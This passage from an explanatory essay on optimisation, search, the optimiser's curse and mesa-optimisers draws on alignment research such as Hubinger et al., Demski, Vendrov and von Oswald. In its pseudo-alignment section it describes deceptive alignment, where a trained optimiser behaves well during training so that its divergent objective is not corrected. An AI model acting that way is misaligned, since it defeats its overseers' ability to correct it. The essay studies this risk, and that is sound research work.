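Which method takes less effort depends on how many searches she will make. If one weighing takes as much effort as five comparisons, building the spreadsheet takes as much effort as 5,000 comparisons, and each search adds the equivalent of 5 more. The spreadsheet then takes less total effort than the balance from the third reference weight onward. If half the rocks are heavier than each reference, the balance needs only about 1,500 comparisons per search, and the spreadsheet takes less total effort from the fourth onward.

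With only a balance, she can make a map in advance by sorting the rocks. If rock A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, she doesn't have to compare A with C, so sorting takes only $O(n \log n)$ comparisons. For 1,000 rocks, a standard method needs at most about 9,000. She can then find the place of a new reference weight in about ten comparisons, by starting in the middle of the order and halving the remaining range each time. Wentworth overestimates the work of making the map. He says it would mean comparing all pairs of rocks, an effort that grows as $n^2$ and would take 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 rocks.

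| Reference weights | Balance only | Scale and spreadsheet | Pile sorted by balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 5,005 | 9,010 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 5,010 | 9,020 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 5,015 | 9,030 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 5,025 | 9,050 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 5,500 | 10,000 |

All the figures are numbers of comparisons, and those for the balance alone are upper limits. The sorted order gives less information than the spreadsheet. It shows which rock is heaviest, but not which rocks together weigh 20 kilograms.

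### The case for a model and the case for the world

The main advantage of a model is that it can store information before anyone knows what the information is for. The spreadsheet is just as useful for finding the lightest rock as for matching a reference weight. In Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, the task also arrives after the data. A model is also easier to arrange than the world, because sorting a column of numbers is much faster than sorting a thousand rocks.

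Someone still has to guess what kind of information will be useful. If the task turns out to be finding the prettiest rock, a list of masses won't help. The courier that merged the green door with the brown one had the same problem when it received the leaflet.

Searching the world requires far fewer assumptions than searching a model. The woman with the balance only has to trust the balance. With the spreadsheet, she has to trust that the scale stays accurate, the masses are precise enough, nobody has corrupted the file, and she will find the right rock at the end. Wentworth notes that many feedback controllers work well even when the model of the system is somewhat wrong. For example, a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm enough, without needing any information about whether a window is open.

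The disadvantage is that real trials take time and can do damage. A courier that tries five routes to a customer has to drive all five. If it discovers a weak bridge by driving onto it, the bridge may collapse and leave the courier unable to try another route.

### Is there really a difference?

A map differs from what it represents, even though both are physical. An entry in a spreadsheet of rock masses can be wrong about its rock, and someone can compare entries without touching the rocks. Some readers have doubted the distinction because the spreadsheet is also part of the world, but these differences remain whether the map is made of paper, silicon or neurons.

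A related objection is that all search takes place in a model, because even someone looking around a park for an ice-cream stand relies on a picture her brain has built from her senses. On this view, a thermostat searches a very abstract map with two states, too cold and warm enough. One can describe it this way, but unlike a route planner, the thermostat doesn't predict the results of its options, heating and not heating, and then choose between them.

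The claim that the difference is one of degree is harder to deny. In the sorted pile example, the searcher uses the record to choose which rock to weigh next and the balance to decide which half of the pile to look in, so the search uses both the model and the world. For systems like this, it's more informative to state how much each decision depends on predictions and how much on real trials, including the resources those trials use, than to choose one label.

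Many real systems alternate between searching a model and searching the world. A missile may use satellite positioning to get near its target and then switch to its own sensors. Robots often use model-predictive control, in which a planner compares sequences of actions in a model. The robot carries out the first action, observes what happened and plans again. Because each new plan starts from what the robot observed, errors can't build up as far. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 100-step plan goes entirely as predicted only 37% of the time.

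The labels therefore fit individual steps better than whole systems. The robot searches a model when it ranks action sequences, and it corrects itself by observing the result in the world.

### Optimisation seen from outside

Another approach is to define optimisation by a system's behaviour, regardless of how the system works. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The system includes everything involved, such as a building site together with its workers and materials. If someone removes a wall at night, the workers rebuild it the next day.

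Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess $x$ and repeatedly moves it downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if interrupted this way. The basin of guesses that lead to 1.414 is also limited, however. With Flint's step size of 0.001, an overwritten guess of −3 leads to −1.414, the function's other minimum, and a guess of 100 makes the numbers grow without limit.

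By this definition, a bottle cap is not an optimising system. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside doesn't go back in. A satellite isn't an optimising system either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which regrows after losing a branch.

Flint describes such systems as varying in robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large those disturbances can be. They also differ in whether an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part it acts on. This is easy for a robot that moves a vase, but a tree has no such division. They differ, too, in how easily someone can change the target. A small change to the robot's memory may send the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a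 different valley.

The courier and its town form an optimising system, because the courier will still deliver if someone moves it to another junction halfway through a trip. The same is true of the courier whose network amounts to a table of a million turns, even though it compares no routes. But a courier that searches a badly wrong map may never deliver anything. A system can therefore search internally without forming an optimising system with its surroundings, and vice versa. The definition also leaves open whether the target is the customer or the blue door.

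Critics have found the definition both too narrow and too broad. It excludes a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation in one step, because nothing in the program moves gradually towards a target, yet the program seems to be optimising. It includes both a spreading epidemic and a trained courier, although only the courier has learned how to act in different situations. *Defining optimization*, a research group's page about its work, still lists finding a good definition as a core problem.

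### Working out the answer or remembering it

An agent that doesn't search when it acts may owe its skill to a search that took place earlier. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by a researcher who writes as Beren, introduces a distinction from statistics that covers this case. A direct optimiser works out a solution to each new problem when it meets it:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{J}(s,a)$$

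Here $s$ is the situation and $\hat{J}(s,a)$ is the predicted score of action or plan $a$. An amortised optimiser has instead fitted a function $f_\phi$ to many situations $s_i$ for which good answers $a_i$ were available:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\phi(s_i), a_i\big)$$

In a new situation it returns $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the function's answers are from the good ones. "Amortised" is an accounting term, and here it means that the large amount of computation needed for fitting is spread over many uses that each take little. Reinforcement learning has no list of good answers, so model-free methods use reward instead to adjust the policy.

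In the courier's town, each of the 1,000 junctions has three onward streets. A simple algorithm can find the best turn towards a customer from every junction by working outwards from the customer's junction and checking each of the 3,000 streets once. Filling the whole table of a million turns takes 1,000 such searches, or 3 million checks. After that, each turn takes a single lookup, so the table takes less computation than a new search for each delivery once the courier has made more than about 1,000 deliveries.

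If the street from junction 412 to 413 closes, a courier that searches can delete it from its map and run another 3,000 checks to find a new route. A courier that uses the table will keep going into the closed street until someone fills in the table again. A neural network is more flexible than a table because it can generalise to situations outside its training data, though Beren doubts that current networks can do so very far from that data. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave in ways quite unlike anything it did before. Beren says that with unlimited computing power it would find the optimal solution, but this assumes that its model is right.

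Amortised optimisation differs from search over the world. Training a policy entirely in a simulator is search over a model, though the trained policy may not compare any options when it acts. If it observes its surroundings after each action and responds, it is a controller in Demski's sense.

Beren connects the distinction to Turner's argument about reward. An amortised policy repeats and extends behaviour that brought reward in training, but a planner that evaluates its options with a reward function does aim at reward. A mesa-optimiser would be a direct optimiser that training produced inside a network.

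Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. MuZero, for example, starts its search from a trained network's suggestions. People also do both when they drive a familiar road without thinking about it but plan another route if the road is closed. A later post about Beren's distinction between the two methods treats them as ends of a spectrum.

### The optimiser's curse

When an agent searches a model, it picks the option that looks best in the model. An option can look best because it is good or because the model overestimates its value. Comparing more options makes the agent more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to pick one whose value is overestimated.

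*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analysed this effect for business decisions. In its simplest example, three alternatives all have a true value of 0, and the estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who chooses it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 alternatives, the disappointment is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

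The effect weakens when the alternatives' true values differ. Smith and Winkler also tried true values spaced at equal distances. At a spacing of 1, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 (they first reported 0.22 but published a correction in 2007), and the decision-maker picks the best alternative 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3, the disappointment falls to 0.07, and she picks the best alternative 98% of the time.

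A planning agent usually faces many plans of differing quality. Suppose each plan's true value $V$ and the model's error $X$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent sees only their sum, $U = V + X$. Since value and error vary equally, on average half of any high score is value and half is error. The highest-scoring of 10 plans has an average score of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 plans, these averages rise to about 4.6 and 2.3.

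More search still helps here, since the plan from the larger set is twice as good. But the model also overestimates that plan by twice as much, even though the model is no worse. An agent with a perfect model would have found a plan worth 3.2 among the 1,000. If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the best of 1,000 plans would appear to be worth about 10 but actually be worth about 1.

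Search over the world has this problem too. A courier that drives each route once and keeps the fastest will tend to pick one where the lights happened to be green. But if it drives each route several times, the luck averages out. With four independent trials of each of the 1,000 plans, the chosen plan would be worth about 2.9. Running the same model four times doesn't help if it makes the same mistake each time.

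### Correcting for the curse

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as evidence and combining it with what one knew beforehand, using Bayes' rule. For normal distributions with mean 0 this means multiplying the score by a fraction:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of the true values and of the errors. If all plans have equally uncertain scores, the correction makes the agent's expectations realistic but doesn't change its choice. It can change the choice if some scores are less reliable than others. For example, the courier's model may give 4 to a route along well-known streets, with an error variance of 1, and 5 to a route through a district the courier has hardly visited, with an error variance of 4. The corrected values are 2 and 1, so the courier should take the well-known streets.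 *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) also finds that shrinking noisy estimates in this way can lead to a different and better choice.

To make the correction, the agent has to know how large its errors are. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the curse as the easiest case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They warn that the Bayesian correction is trustworthy only if the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and that it often takes too much computation. In a harder case, which they call extremal Goodhart, the relation between score and value holds in ordinary conditions but changes sharply when an agent pushes the score to an extreme.

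A model can mislead in this way even if it is accurate on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which past treatments were spread at random over a range, and a model fitted to the results is accurate, stable and well calibrated. Yet the treatment that the model rates highest is at the very end of the range and has no real benefit. Choosing the highest-rated treatment leads to the region where the model fails, so a low average error on past data gives little protection.

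For the courier, that region might be the imaginary short cut through the park. If the model has every other street right, its average error is tiny, but the better the search, the more reliably it will find routes that use the short cut. MuZero has some protection because its search stays close to actions that its trained policy makes likely.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The calculation with 1,000 plans assumed normal errors, which are very rarely enormous. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function, so enormous errors occasionally occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the effect of such errors in learned rewards, but part of its analysis requires only that a score be the sum of a true value and an error. That part considers an optimiser that accepts only options whose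 score exceeds a threshold $t$, and examines what happens as $t$ rises.

Assume that value and error are independent. If the error has a heavy tail and the value has a sufficiently lighter one, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

The options with the highest scores are then on average no better than options picked at random, because an extreme score almost always comes from one extreme error, which carries no information about the option's value. If the error has a light enough tail and true values have no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options instead grows without limit.

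In one example, the plans' true values are normally distributed, and the errors in estimating them follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. The plan with the highest estimate out of 1,000 looks worth about 14 but is worth about 0.35. Out of a million, it looks worth about 140 but is worth about 0.035, so searching a thousand times as many plans makes the result ten times worse. With normal errors of the same variance, the larger search would improve the result from about 1.6 to about 2.4.

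Light-tailed errors can still mislead a search if they depend on a plan's true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a model that scores very good and very bad plans exactly right but makes large, normally distributed errors on plans with true values between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to overrated plans in that middle range, so the agent ends up with a plan worth at most about 1 however hard it searches.

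It is hard to tell in advance which kind of error a model makes. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores that two openly available reward models gave to text and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They caution that they couldn't search all possible texts and that errors and values are probably not independent. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) lists inferring the tail of the error from a sample as an open problem. This is hard because a sample of ordinary plans may contain none of the rare, enormous errors that a strong search would find.

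One response is to search less hard. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that starts with a collection of plans for which it trusts the model's average error to be small, then picks at random from the top fraction $f$ instead of taking the single best plan. In the worst case, the model's whole overestimate falls on that top fraction, so the expected error is at most $1/f$ times the average. For an agent that picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times the average error, however the errors are distributed.

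## Mesa-optimisers: trained systems that run their own search

Engineers wrote MuZero's search by hand, but training could in principle produce a mesa-optimiser, a network that runs a search nobody programmed. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because this optimiser sits one level below the procedure that trained it. They call that procedure, which is usually gradient descent, the base optimiser. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

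### The definition clause by clause

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system.

A system counts as an optimiser because its algorithm searches internally, whatever results it gets. The courier with a table of a million turns delivers as reliably as one that plans, but it isn't an optimiser. Neither is a courier that finds customers by driving around and turning back at dead ends, since its search takes place in the streets. Image classifiers generally aren't optimisers either, because they don't run an optimisation of their own, even though training has optimised them to label pictures correctly.

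The options can be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. Read generously, this is broad enough to cover almost every trained policy. At every corner, for example, the courier's network computes a score for each turning and usually takes the highest, which could be called a search over a handful of options. Whether it is a search depends on where the scores come from. The network is searching if it predicts where each turning leads and rates the result, but not if the scores only reflect which turnings preceded rewards in training.

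The definition doesn't specify what makes an objective "explicit". A workable test is whether the network has a part that rates options, and whether changing only that part, not the map or the search, changes which option wins. In a planning courier, replacing "the parcel is with the customer" with "the parcel is on the riverbank" would send parcels to the river. The table has no such part, so someone would have to refill its million entries to redirect the parcels. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one.

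### Why the objectives can differ

If the network's own search is perfect, its mesa-objective and the base objective are related as follows:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training scores only the behaviour of the policy $\pi_\theta$, so two policies with different mesa-objectives $O_{\text{mesa}}$ receive the same score if they behave the same way in training.

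The behavioural objective is the reward an observer would infer from an agent's behaviour through perfect inverse reinforcement learning. It can differ from the mesa-objective if the observer mistakes an error in the agent's map for one of its aims, as could happen with the pizza drone. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a mesa-optimiser's behaviour will look like a coherent attempt to achieve something, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such coherence.

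"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines inner alignment as the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. A courier that runs red lights because its reward doesn't penalise doing so has an outer alignment problem. One that looks for blue doors, although it was rewarded for reaching customers, has an inner alignment problem.

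### Pseudo-alignment

A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in every situation the optimiser may meet later. Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways this can happen.

In proxy alignment, the mesa-objective correlates with the base objective during training. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It cleans floors as a side effect, but if it gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot aims to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors to get the dust, but if it finds a potted plant, it will vacuum up the soil instead. The two objectives may also have a common cause. In the courier example, arriving at the customer's house brings the courier to both the customer and the blue door.

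In approximate alignment, the network can't represent the base objective exactly. A small network trained to deliver parcels might rank outcomes by whether the parcel is within two metres of the customer, which nearly always means it has been delivered.

In suboptimality alignment, a system behaves well because of a mistake. For example, a robot that aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence will clean a room diligently if it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys the dirt. It stops cleaning when it learns otherwise, so a more accurate world model makes its behaviour worse even if its surroundings haven't changed.

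In deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimiser whose objective differs from the base objective learns what the base objective is and optimises for it during training, so that training won't modify its own objective. This requires an objective that extends across training updates, some model of how training selects it, and an expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end.

### Why training might produce a search

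Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks, limited capacity and a bias towards compact solutions all favour search. In their account, finding a good policy takes a minimum amount of optimisation, measured in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining candidates. Training can do this work in advance, or the network can do it when it acts. In noughts and crosses, a few simple rules give perfect play, so a program doesn't need to search. The best chess and Go programs at the time learned from training and also searched during play.

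To show why variety matters, they imagine $N$ kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Training has a total optimisation power of $P$ bits. It spends $f(x)$ of them on building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself, and spreads the rest over the $N$ situations. It then does best to choose

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose that $P$ is 10,000 bits and that each bit of search ability takes 100 bits to build. Putting everything into search then gives 100 bits for each kind of situation, however many kinds there are. Training without search divides the 10,000 bits equally among the $N$ kinds of situation, so each gets 1,000 bits if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 bits if there are 1,000. In this example, search is better whenever $N$ exceeds 100.

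The model assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, but real tasks usually overlap. For example, from most places in a town, the best turns to take are the same for two neighbouring houses. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications.

Their argument from compactness doesn't depend on the policies being completely different. They say that training tends to favour less complex policies, and that a search procedure is a compressed form of all the answers it can produce. The courier's town shows how much space this can save. Each junction has four exits, including the one the courier arrived by. Specifying an exit takes 2 bits, and specifying one of 1,000 junctions takes about 10. A table of the next turn for every start and destination therefore takes $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 2$, or 2 million bits. A map listing where every exit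 leads takes $1{,}000 \times 4 \times 10$, or 40,000 bits. A planner also needs a search routine, which might take another 5,000 bits.

| Possible destinations | Table of turns (bits) | Map and search routine (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 45,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
| 23 | 46,000 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 45,000 |

If every parcel goes to the same depot, the table is more than 20 times smaller than the map and search routine. The map and search routine are smaller only when there are at least 23 destinations. With 1,000 destinations, they are about 44 times smaller than the table.

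Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which search could be the more compact solution even if training includes only one maze. A network receives the maze as input and has to output a path through it. If the maze is long enough, a routine that solves any maze has a shorter description than the list of turns for this one. But this network doesn't have to store a map, because the maze is in its input. If the courier's list included all the streets, a planning courier would need only the 5,000-bit routine. Memorising a single route takes 2 bits per turn, or 40 bits for 20 turns, so the routine would be more compact only if the route had more than 2,500 turns.

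Limited capacity can rule out the table. A network with 100,000 weights of 16 bits each has 1.6 million bits, so it can't store 2 million bits of separate entries. A network with a million such weights could store the table eight times over, so only a bias towards compact solutions would favour search.

Search also takes time at every step, while the table needs only a lookup. A search that works outwards from the customer one street at a time needs 20 rounds to reach a courier 20 streets away, and each round depends on the one before. A ten-layer network that performs one round per layer would get only halfway. A memory that carries results from one move to the next would help. Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalising slow networks would make mesa-optimisers less likely. But if one still arose, the penalty would favour proxy goals that are quick to evaluate. For the courier, checking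 for blue paint may take less computation than working out who the customer is.

Finally, gradient descent has to be able to produce the search through small changes to the weights. It may never produce a routine that is useless until most of it is in place. The courier's search could perhaps develop gradually, since looking one street ahead already helps when the customer is next door.

### Does gradient descent reward compactness?

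In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Vendrov disputes the argument from compactness. He says that program length is a misleading measure of simplicity because it ignores the time and memory a program uses. Human programmers tend to write short programs to save their own time, and the shortest program is often an explicit search. Gradient descent instead adjusts the numbers in a computation of fixed size. Vendrov's example allows at most 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A search would use part of this budget that could go towards better heuristics, and its shorter description would bring little or no advantage under gradient descent.

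A commenter replies that behaviours with short descriptions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training that starts from random weights is more likely to find them. Vendrov answers that gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, a measure of a function's size, and that these needn't have short descriptions. If he is right, the courier's saving of nearly 2 million bits is weak evidence of what training would produce.

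Simple rules are another alternative to search, besides the full table. If the town is roughly a grid of 32 by 32 streets, storing every junction's position takes about 10,000 bits. A rule such as "if the customer is further north than east, take the north exit" then gives a good turn most of the time without comparing routes. It fails at rivers and dead ends, but training could add further rules, such as going to the bridge first when the customer is across the river. A regular street plan would also allow a more compact map, so the main advantage of such rules is their speed.

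Vendrov cites AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, as evidence that heuristics can perform well. He thinks it very likely that AlphaStar doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. This is a guess about how the network works, and strong play doesn't confirm it. He also accepts that training may favour search in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes. The puzzle game Sokoban is a similar case, and researchers have found evidence of search in a network trained on it.

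Part of the disagreement is about the word "search". Vendrov uses it for processes that evaluate many candidates and return the best. Wentworth, replying to him, uses it for any general procedure that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. He thinks listing actions and checking their consequences is a very inefficient way to do this. People solving hard problems mostly think about subproblems and analogies, which Wentworth counts as search and Vendrov doesn't. When another commenter objects that this definition would include lookup tables, Wentworth replies that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems.

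So a network could have a search in Wentworth's sense while evaluating very few options. He argues that training will favour such a procedure because some heuristics work across many problems and because search is recursive, meaning that it can solve subproblems in the same way as the whole problem. The courier, for example, could use the same routine to find a way to the bridge and then from the bridge to the customer.

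Humans are the usual example of a mesa-optimiser. Evolution, the base optimiser, selected them for genetic fitness, but they pursue other aims. This example is weaker evidence about gradient descent than it looks. Evolution has to specify a brain through a much smaller amount of DNA, which favours compact solutions, whereas gradient descent sets the weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues mention this difference themselves, and it is one of Vendrov's reasons for doubting the comparison.

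Some people argue instead that a mesa-optimiser must be more complex than an ordinary predictor because it needs a goal and a search as well as a world model. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski answers that nobody knows how to prove such a lower bound on a mesa-optimiser's complexity. If there were one, he says, choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data would be enough to avoid mesa-optimisers.

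### Controllers that compare nothing

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski prefers a broader category than systems that search internally. He uses "mesa-searcher" for a network that searches and "mesa-controller" for any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective, whether or not it searches. Like the guided missile discussed earlier, a mesa-controller may have a world model that represents its target and still use a formula to choose its action.

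He argues that there is no clear boundary between searching and remembering. He describes a range of strategies from exhaustive search to lookup tables, which the courier could use as follows:

| Strategy | A courier that uses it |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | Scores all 3.5 billion drives of 20 moves |
| Search with heuristics | Explores streets that lead towards the customer first |
| Efficient iteration | Works outwards from the customer, visiting each junction once |
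| Direct calculation | Works out the turn from the two positions by a formula |
| Decision tree | Asks whether the customer is across the river, then in which district |
| Lookup table | Reads the turn from a million entries |

Demski proposes including all of these, because a controller is as concerning as an equally effective searcher. He adds that if controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are just an easier case of the same problem.

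Richard Ngo objects that the category then includes every highly competent policy. Demski responds by excluding systems that are totally myopic in some sense, though he hasn't settled on which sense. A system that only answers the current question, without regard to what happens afterwards, may answer badly but doesn't steer the world towards any particular outcome.

A controller may also seem unlikely to be badly misaligned, since it is unclear why a network would memorise effective ways to achieve something it was never trained to achieve. Demski replies that realistic controllers aren't pure lookup tables. They compress their strategies, and a compressed strategy can extend to new situations in the wrong way. For example, the courier that calculates its turn from two positions may use the blue door's position as one of them. If someone paints a different door blue, it will take an efficient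 route there without comparing routes.

A table could make the same mistake, but it couldn't find new ways of reaching the door when the streets change. Demski therefore thinks an explicit objective may be the most important requirement. A system that has learned one unintended behaviour is unlikely to learn others that serve the same unintended goal unless it has compressed its strategies around a representation of that goal. He thinks this definition might be the most useful in practice, but he doesn't want it to replace the broader one, because requiring an explicit objective could exclude systems that matter, such as controllers as capable as the plants in *Selection vs Control*.

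### Regression inside a transformer

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, claim to have found mesa-optimisers in transformers they trained to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest task, each item $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and a matrix turns it into the next one. The matrix is fixed within each sequence but differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the items it has seen, without changing its own weights.

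The claim is that the network fits a small model of its own to each sequence. This model predicts $\Phi s_t$ as the next item, where $\Phi$ is the network's implicit estimate of the matrix, and the fit minimises

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2$$

In the sequence 1, 2, 4, each item is a single number and the next should be 8. If $\Phi$ starts at 0, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises it to 1, giving a prediction of 4. Two more steps raise it to 1.5 and then 1.75, giving predictions of 6 and 7.

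Von Oswald and colleagues prove that one layer of linear attention can make exactly the same prediction as one such step. Linear attention is a simplified form of the component that lets transformers combine information from earlier items. The layer adds up every item after the first, weighting each by the product of the item before it and the current item. In the example, this gives $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 \times 4 + 4 \times 2 \times 4) = 4$.

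When the researchers trained a single layer of this kind, it learned almost exactly this calculation. Deeper networks learned a more complicated calculation that also rescales the data so that each step makes more progress. The researchers could describe each attention head in these networks with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 and lose almost nothing, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimiser. They therefore used probes to predict the next item from individual layers. The predictions were more accurate from deeper layers and after longer sequences, as would be expected if the networks were optimising gradually.

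The results were similar for standard transformers with up to seven attention layers. The early layers combined each item with the one before it, which provides the pairs needed for fitting. The prediction errors closely matched those of the theoretical algorithm run for as many steps as the network had layers. This match is more impressive because von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network. Still, a different algorithm could have similar errors, and a probe shows that information is present, not how the network uses it. The evidence for the single layer is much stronger because its weights have the predicted form.

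In a 2024 workshop abstract about this work, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues propose that transformers perform so well because their design has a bias towards mesa-optimisation. The experiments all used artificial sequences, so they can't establish this for language models.

It is debatable whether even the single layer meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser. They count learning algorithms as optimisers because these search a space of parameters, and here $\Phi$ is a set of parameters that moves towards a lower $L_t$. But the layer only computes a weighted sum, and never calculates $L_t or tries out different values of $\Phi$. The objective appears only in a mathematically equivalent description of that sum, so the layer fails the definition if "explicitly represented" is read strictly.

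The network's learned procedure isn't clearly a search either. Vendrov says in a comment that he wouldn't call an algorithm very search-like if it takes five steps of gradient descent and then acts, since most of the work is in setting up the starting point and the error signal. Wentworth counts gradient descent as search because it accepts a very broad class of objectives, but this procedure only fits models by squared error. Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a new kind of layer that optimises better than the learned procedure but looks even less like a search, because it calculates the best $\Phi$ directly, with no sequence of improving guesses.

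Demski uses a separate term, mesa-learning, for learning algorithms that arise inside a trained system, whether or not they involve search. The term fits this case well and avoids suggesting that the network has a goal like the courier's, since $L_t$ only measures how well a model fits past numbers and doesn't rank states of the world.

Even so, the learned objective can be wrong for a new task. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks a series of unrelated examples, each an input followed by its correct answer. The networks improved as they saw more examples, but they did worse than they could have because they still paired every item with the next one, which had been right for every sequence in training. On the new task, this pairing correctly matched each input with its answer, but it also matched each answer with the next, unrelated input. With 10 examples, 9 of the 19 pairs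 were spurious.

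## Evidence of search inside trained networks

The transformers that von Oswald and colleagues studied only predict the next item in a sequence. For agents that act, researchers have relied on four kinds of evidence of search, each weaker on its own than it may seem: future moves that they can read from the activations, interventions that redirect behaviour, alternatives that the network compares and drops, and better results when the network has extra time to compute.

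Suppose a probe can read a courier's next 20 turns from its activations before it sets off. The courier may have planned the turns, but they also follow from its position and the customer's, so a powerful enough probe could work them out from a network that only stores those two junctions. To be evidence of planning, the probe therefore has to be simple and do much better than a similar probe given only the courier's input.

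Changing the information that a probe reads from a network can show whether the network uses it. In a navigation task, changing the representation that determines the next turn will redirect even an agent that doesn't plan ahead, so edits to representations of later turns are more informative. Improvement with extra computation time is also ambiguous, because any calculation with many steps benefits from more time, whether or not it compares options. The most direct evidence of search would be a network that represents two routes at once, with one suppressing the other unless researchers block the comparison.

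*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) distinguishes plans from search. It defines a plan as any sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A network can therefore contain a plan without having searched for it.

### An agent that solves box puzzles

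Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The usual research version has four boxes, four targets and an 8-by-8 playing area. The agent gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

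Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, used model-free reinforcement learning to train an agent on this game. Its network, called DRC, has no parts designed for planning. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in sequence. Each layer has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these numbers taken across the whole board. A layer updates each square mostly from the 3-by-3 block of squares around it.

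After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 96% for the next best network and 84% for an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating the future. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. Their agent's success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. When they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network gained nothing.

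They defended the behavioural standard by asking whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should fail to count as planning. The distinction may not matter for predicting what an agent will do in familiar conditions, but it matters for deciding whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser, because that term depends on how the agent computes its actions. Explicit search also solved more of the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small version solved 94% in 10 hours.

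### Plans in the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted an agent as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

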